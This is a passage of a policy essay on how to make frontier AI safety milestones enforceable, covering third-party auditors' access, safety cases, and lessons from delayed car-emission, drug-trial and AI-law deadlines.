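Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, would define each level of risk by listing tasks that a model at that level can do. He objects to phrases such as "significant uplift" in Meta's framework because two evaluators could apply them differently to the same model. A model would reach his third level of autonomy if, for example, researchers using it advanced the state of the art more than twice as fast as a team without it. "Twice as fast" is clearer than "significant",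 but testing it would mean finding two equally good teams and comparing them. His levels also cover any unlisted task of "equal complexity or safety consequence", which is sensible but brings back some of the judgement he wants to remove.

Pistillo also proposes safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Developers would make one for each new system, at least before they develop it further, before they use it internally and before they release it. They would hold the system back if they couldn't make the case.

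This changes who bears the burden when the evidence is unclear. Under a capability trigger, an inconclusive test may leave the developer free to continue, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Under a safety-case rule, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so OpenAI would have had to explain estimates that ranged from 11 to over 270 hours.

However, Pistillo admits that safety cases for AI are still best guesses and fall well short of those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Filing a safety case by a set date is an output milestone that is easy to enforce, but a requirement that the case be convincing is much harder to enforce because the result depends on who has to be convinced.

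### Who could do the checking

Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and a developer can't replace them if it dislikes their findings. In the United States the obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But outsiders can check whether officials applied the criteria correctly only if they can see those criteria, and the administration has kept its framework for voluntary model reviews private.

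Licensed private auditors could do more of the checking, but the developer usually pays them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company and overlooked signs of fraud. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in a developer or hope to work there later. They suggest Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a better model. These grew out of an association that business owners founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. A government could go further by charging every developer a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, although it is paying Accenture directly for now.

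Evaluators placed inside companies see the most, but their terms of access vary a great deal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | The model, a version without guardrails, and its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
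| SecureBio at Anthropic | What it needs for narrow reviews | Anthropic must give permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, under the November agreement | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Apollo, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff can see | METR, but Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information |

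METR warned in June that the public shouldn't treat its test of Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR has much better terms at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say publicly when it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Apart from an exception for model architecture, those terms come close to the access and publication rules in the draft clause, so a developer could hardly call the clause unworkable.

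The terms can also change quickly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without its approval. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Unless a law requires such publication rights, a company could presumably refuse them just as quickly in its next contract.

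A more troublesome restriction in Apollo's agreement prevents it from publishing what OpenAI employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Employees may also be nervous about talking. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Because employees may fear speaking, the draft clause lets any of them talk to the auditor, and a statute could add protection from dismissal.

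There are also very few people to do this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier lab. His firm sells security services, but he is probably right that six people will struggle to read everything an employee can see while also designing their own tests. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, roughly the amount Anthropic earns in nine hours.

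METR also works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, doubts that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make experienced evaluators even scarcer. If all six signatories had to meet the draft clause, their audit reports would be due on the same day and their retests in the same fortnight. A regulator could make the dates more realistic by staggering them, starting with the developers whose models pose the greatest risk.

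## Do the dates hold when regulator and company both want more time?

A larger penalty deters a company only if officials are willing to impose it. If the penalty is closure and the public depends on the company, officials may do more harm by enforcing the deadline than by extending it. Knowing this, the company may prepare less and reach the deadline unready, which makes an extension hard to refuse.

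### Why a harsh deadline can be weak

Suppose a law forbids a company from selling its product after 1 January unless it has installed a safeguard. Being ready on time costs the company $2 billion more than waiting a year. The company first decides whether to prepare. If it isn't ready, the regulator decides how to respond.

| What happens | Cost to the company | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
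| The company is ready on time | $2 billion | None |
| It isn't ready, and the regulator closes it for a year | $20 billion | $30 billion in lost jobs and services |
| It isn't ready, and the regulator gives it another year | None | $5 billion in harm from the missing safeguard |
| It isn't ready, and the regulator fines it $3 billion but lets it carry on | $3 billion | $2 billion, after subtracting the fine |

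If the law offers only closure or an extension, a regulator who cares about the public will extend, because an extension causes $5 billion of harm and closure causes $30 billion. The company expects this, so it waits and saves $2 billion. If the law offers the fine instead of closure, the regulator will prefer to collect it, so the company believes the threat even though the penalty is milder. The company would then lose $3 billion by waiting and only $2 billion by preparing, so it prepares.

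The threat of closure can still motivate companies, since they can't be sure what officials will do. This company should prepare if it thinks closure is more than 10% likely. If its rivals were ready and customers could switch to them, closing this company alone might cost the public only $3 billion, and the regulator would do it. A late company is therefore least likely to be closed when its rivals are late too.

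A company's voluntary promises have the same weakness. Anthropic's pledge to pause would have been very expensive to keep, and the company dropped it before it had to pause.

### The 1975 car deadline

On 31 December 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions in their 1975 models to at least 90% below the 1970 limits. Nobody knew how to do this in a mass-produced car. Gerard and Lave call this technology forcing, which means setting a standard that existing technology can't meet.

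The penalty was effectively closure, because a manufacturer couldn't legally sell a model that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not certified, and the maximum fine of $10,000 per car was more than most new cars cost. Congress also let the EPA suspend the standards for one year if a company had made all good-faith efforts, the technology wasn't available and a National Academy of Sciences study didn't show otherwise, and the delay was essential to the public interest or public health.

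Five manufacturers applied for more time in spring 1972, and the EPA refused them all that May on thin evidence. Cars had to stay within the emission limits for 50,000 miles. The agency had data on about 500 test vehicles, but only one had met both limits and none had been driven that far. It adjusted the companies' test results for factors such as lead in the fuel, wear and replacement parts, and predicted from the adjusted figures that the companies could probably meet the limits.

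The manufacturers sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges noted that about one in seven American jobs depended on making cars, and wrote that the power to shut the industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised". They thought a one-year delay would do little environmental damage, partly because 1974 models already had to emit far less than uncontrolled cars.

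An EPA official had argued that refusing more time was the safer mistake, because the agency could relax the standard later if nobody met it. The court was seriously concerned that this could hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed, the EPA would probably lower the standard to what General Motors could manage, after Ford had already spent money on cleaner cars that drove less well. A late extension can therefore punish the company that prepared best and give its rivals less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

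EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus granted a one-year extension in April 1973 and presented his decision to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, and more delays followed.

| Decision | Who moved the date | Hydrocarbons due | Carbon monoxide due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Original law | 1975 | 1975 |
| 1973 | EPA | 1976 | 1976 |
| 1974 and 1975 | Congress, then the EPA | 1978 | 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress | 1980 | 1981 |

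A 1974 law moved the date to 1977, and the EPA used a renewed power of suspension to add a year, though EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) attributes the whole move to 1978 to Congress in 1974. In 1977 Congress also loosened the limit for a third pollutant, nitrogen oxides, from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. The original 0.4 limit didn't begin to phase in until the 1994 models, 18 years after the first deadline.

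Car makers asked for the delays of 1974 and 1977, but by then the government had its own reasons to agree. After the oil crisis of 1973, it wanted cars that used less fuel. In a statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, President Ford said that most experts agreed tighter emission controls would limit fuel economy, and that all agreed the controls would raise costs for consumers.

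The law still changed cars a great deal. In the early 1950s, a typical new car emitted about 13 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. By 1981 the limits were 0.41 and 3.4 grams, about 97% and 96% lower. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, first appeared on the 1975 models. When Ruckelshaus granted the first extension, he set interim limits that roughly halved what 1974 models could emit, with stricter ones for California. Companies therefore still had a difficult target to meet by 1975.

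It is unclear whether manufacturers would have moved faster if they had believed the original threat. The Justice Department had sued the four largest in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, which at least suggests that they understood the advantage of being late together. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the settlement barred the companies from sharing research on emission controls, so the EPA had to hold hearings to find out what was possible. When the rest of an industry says a deadline is impossible, a rival's success is some of the best evidence a regulator can have. Honda, still a small seller in the United States, had by then built an engine that met the 1975 limits in tests.

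Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the emissions law with a federal airbag mandate dating from 1969. They argue that the way regulators carry out such policies strongly affects how new technology develops and spreads. The airbag rule went through years of postponements and reversals, and Congress eventually required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. The emissions schedule did well by comparison. Its dates slipped by five or six years, but car makers had to meet interim limits throughout.

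### Drug trials promised for later

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as scans showing that tumours shrink, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale. The arrangement depends on the company meeting its milestone after it has received the benefit.

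Companies often run late on confirmatory trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with late trials.

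Whether a trial is late also depends on how much time the deadline allowed. The FDA agrees on the timetable with the manufacturer, so an official who wants to avoid a missed deadline can set a distant one. In 2021 it gave Biogen until 2030 to report the confirmatory trial for its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Deshmukh and colleagues studied 177 trial requirements for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021 and found that completed trials took a median of 3.5 years from approval, according to HCPLive.

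The FDA's ultimate penalty is to withdraw the approval, but by then patients may rely on the drug and doctors may believe in it. Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the inspector general's finding that the agency has trouble withdrawing a drug even when its trial fails to confirm a benefit. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, stayed on the market for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed.

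A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must also report progress every six months, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The trial requirement lets the FDA enforce part of the milestone before approval, when refusal is easier because no patients would lose a drug they have already been prescribed. A company that has recruited patients has also already done some of the work it might otherwise postpone. But the FDA doesn't have to use the power for every drug, and a trial that has started can still finish late. No published study seems to have measured whether the law has reduced delays.

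An AI law could use the same approach. A developer that promises an outside audit within six months of release has little reason to hurry once customers have the model. Requiring the auditor to start work before release, with full access, would leave the developer less to postpone.

### AI deadlines that have already moved

The European Union, Colorado and South Korea have postponed some duties in their AI laws, or the penalties for breaching them. Most of these duties concern uses of AI such as hiring and lending, so the delays are indirect evidence about frontier safety deadlines.

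| Law | Original date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Now 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Now 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | February 2026 | Moved to 30 June 2026, then repealed; a narrower law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | The law started on time, but the government is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year |

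The EU's delay entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the first deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The EU's official reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their enforcement authorities. Companies use these standards to work out how to comply, so without them the duties would have been expensive to meet and compliance would have been hard to judge.

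Companies had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models took effect that August anyway. The EU had published a code of practice for them a few weeks earlier, while the standards for high-risk uses were still missing. Both sets of duties faced the same lobbying, but only the high-risk ones were delayed, which suggests that the missing standards mattered a good deal. Lobbying probably still helped turn a practical problem into a long delay. Companies' experts also help write European standards, so the two causes aren't fully separate.

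The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the dates now in force were originally the latest possible start dates. The final law made them fixed, so companies know exactly when to be ready, but the duties can't start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

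Missing standards explain much less of the delay in Colorado, where people disagreed about what the law should require. Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed the law in 2024 and asked legislators to revisit it. In 2025 they couldn't agree on changes and postponed its start date instead, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry thought the law would make companies avoid the state. The Trump administration opposed it too. By the time Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, Elon Musk had sued, the Justice Department had intervened and a federal court had issued an injunction, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

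The replacement also dropped the requirement that developers and users of AI take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that it removed many testing requirements too. Lobbying and politics seem to be the main reasons for the change, although the governor sincerely disliked the original. A company that had spent money preparing for June 2026 was in Ford's position, while one that had waited saved its money.

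Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that the government refused calls to suspend its AI rules and instead offered a grace period on fines. Officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the responsible ministry as writing that the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

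Companies had some reason to want the grace period, because the ministry published its draft of the detailed rules only about four months before the law took effect. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes the ministry's general policy as "minimum regulation", so the government wanted a gentle start too. The grace period has no fixed end, which makes it easy to prolong. Even after it ends, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a large developer would hardly notice.

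### What governments need from developers

The car industry was hard to punish because it employed so many people. Frontier developers employ far fewer, but governments need them for other reasons. The Pentagon, for example, had trouble giving up Claude. A defence official who depends on a model has a strong reason to ask a regulator for leniency, and may have more influence in government than the regulator.

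Governments also have a financial interest in developers' success. States worry about losing investment, as Colorado did, and the federal government expects tax revenue from a growing industry. It can even become a part owner, as it did at Intel when it gave up the project milestones in exchange for shares.

Competition with China makes it harder still to refuse a company extra time. An American official who delays a model may have to explain later why a Chinese one came first, while any harm the delay prevented would be much less visible. This pressure is weaker for milestones that don't slow research, such as hiring an auditor.

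The government has an advantage that the EPA lacked, because customers can often switch between frontier developers, so suspending one model needn't deprive them of AI. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, when few customers could have come to depend on it. But if all the developers missed the same safety deadline, suspending every new model would be much harder. Staggered deadlines would make it less likely that they were all late at once.

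### Making extensions harder to get

Congress found a partial answer to the car problem in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act. For heavy trucks, it told the EPA to create penalties that manufacturers could pay to keep selling engines that missed a standard. The penalty has to remove the advantage of being late, and it rises over time. So a company that misses the standard can stay open without leaving a rival that met it worse off.

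Navistar needed this option in 2012 because its engines couldn't meet a limit on nitrogen oxides. The EPA set the maximum penalty at $1,919 per engine without first asking for public comments. Competitors that had met the limit sued, and a court threw out the rule because the agency had no good reason to skip that step. Later that year, the EPA issued a new rule with a maximum penalty of $3,775 for the largest engines. Competitors are useful plaintiffs because they understand the technology and lose money when a regulator is too lenient.

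A small penalty also has to be automatic. If an official must decide each time whether to impose it, the developer can still ask for it to be waived. The repeated postponements of REAL ID show how long officials can put off a penalty when they have the choice.

Requiring published reasons makes an extension easier to challenge. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983 because the agency hadn't adequately explained why it didn't require airbags instead. But companies can use the courts too. The manufacturers won their extra year in 1973 after judges found the EPA's reasons for refusing it too weak.

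A legislature can also give the decision to someone who doesn't need the developer's goodwill. Congress did this with military bases, which members had long protected in their own districts. From 1988 an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. An AI panel would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because it would need experts and many of the best ones work for developers or hope to. Its members would also need fixed terms so that a president couldn't replace them over one unpopular decision.

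These methods would work best together. Suppose a developer must fix a serious fault by 30 May or hold back its next model, and it asks for 60 more days. The law could say that:

1. The developer applies by 30 April and shows what it has done so far.
2. An independent panel decides within 14 days and publishes its reasons.
3. The panel can grant one extension of up to 60 days, and must set an interim duty, such as cutting the affected agents off from the internet.
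4. The developer can release its next model during the extension only if the panel finds that the interim duty makes this safe.
5. The developer pays 0.5% of its daily revenue for every extra day.
6. A rival or a member of the public can ask a court to cancel an extension that breaks these rules.

For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 60-day extension would cost about $55 million. A developer that needed the time could afford that, but the charge would give one that merely found the deadline inconvenient a reason to meet it. The charge would be too small if an early release were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the fourth rule matters most for valuable models.

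A legislature can still change the deadlines it wrote into law. Congress postponed the car deadlines in 1974 and 1977, despite the one-year limit it had placed on EPA extensions, and the EU changed its law days before the duties began. But legislators who want to give developers more time would at least have to vote for it in public.
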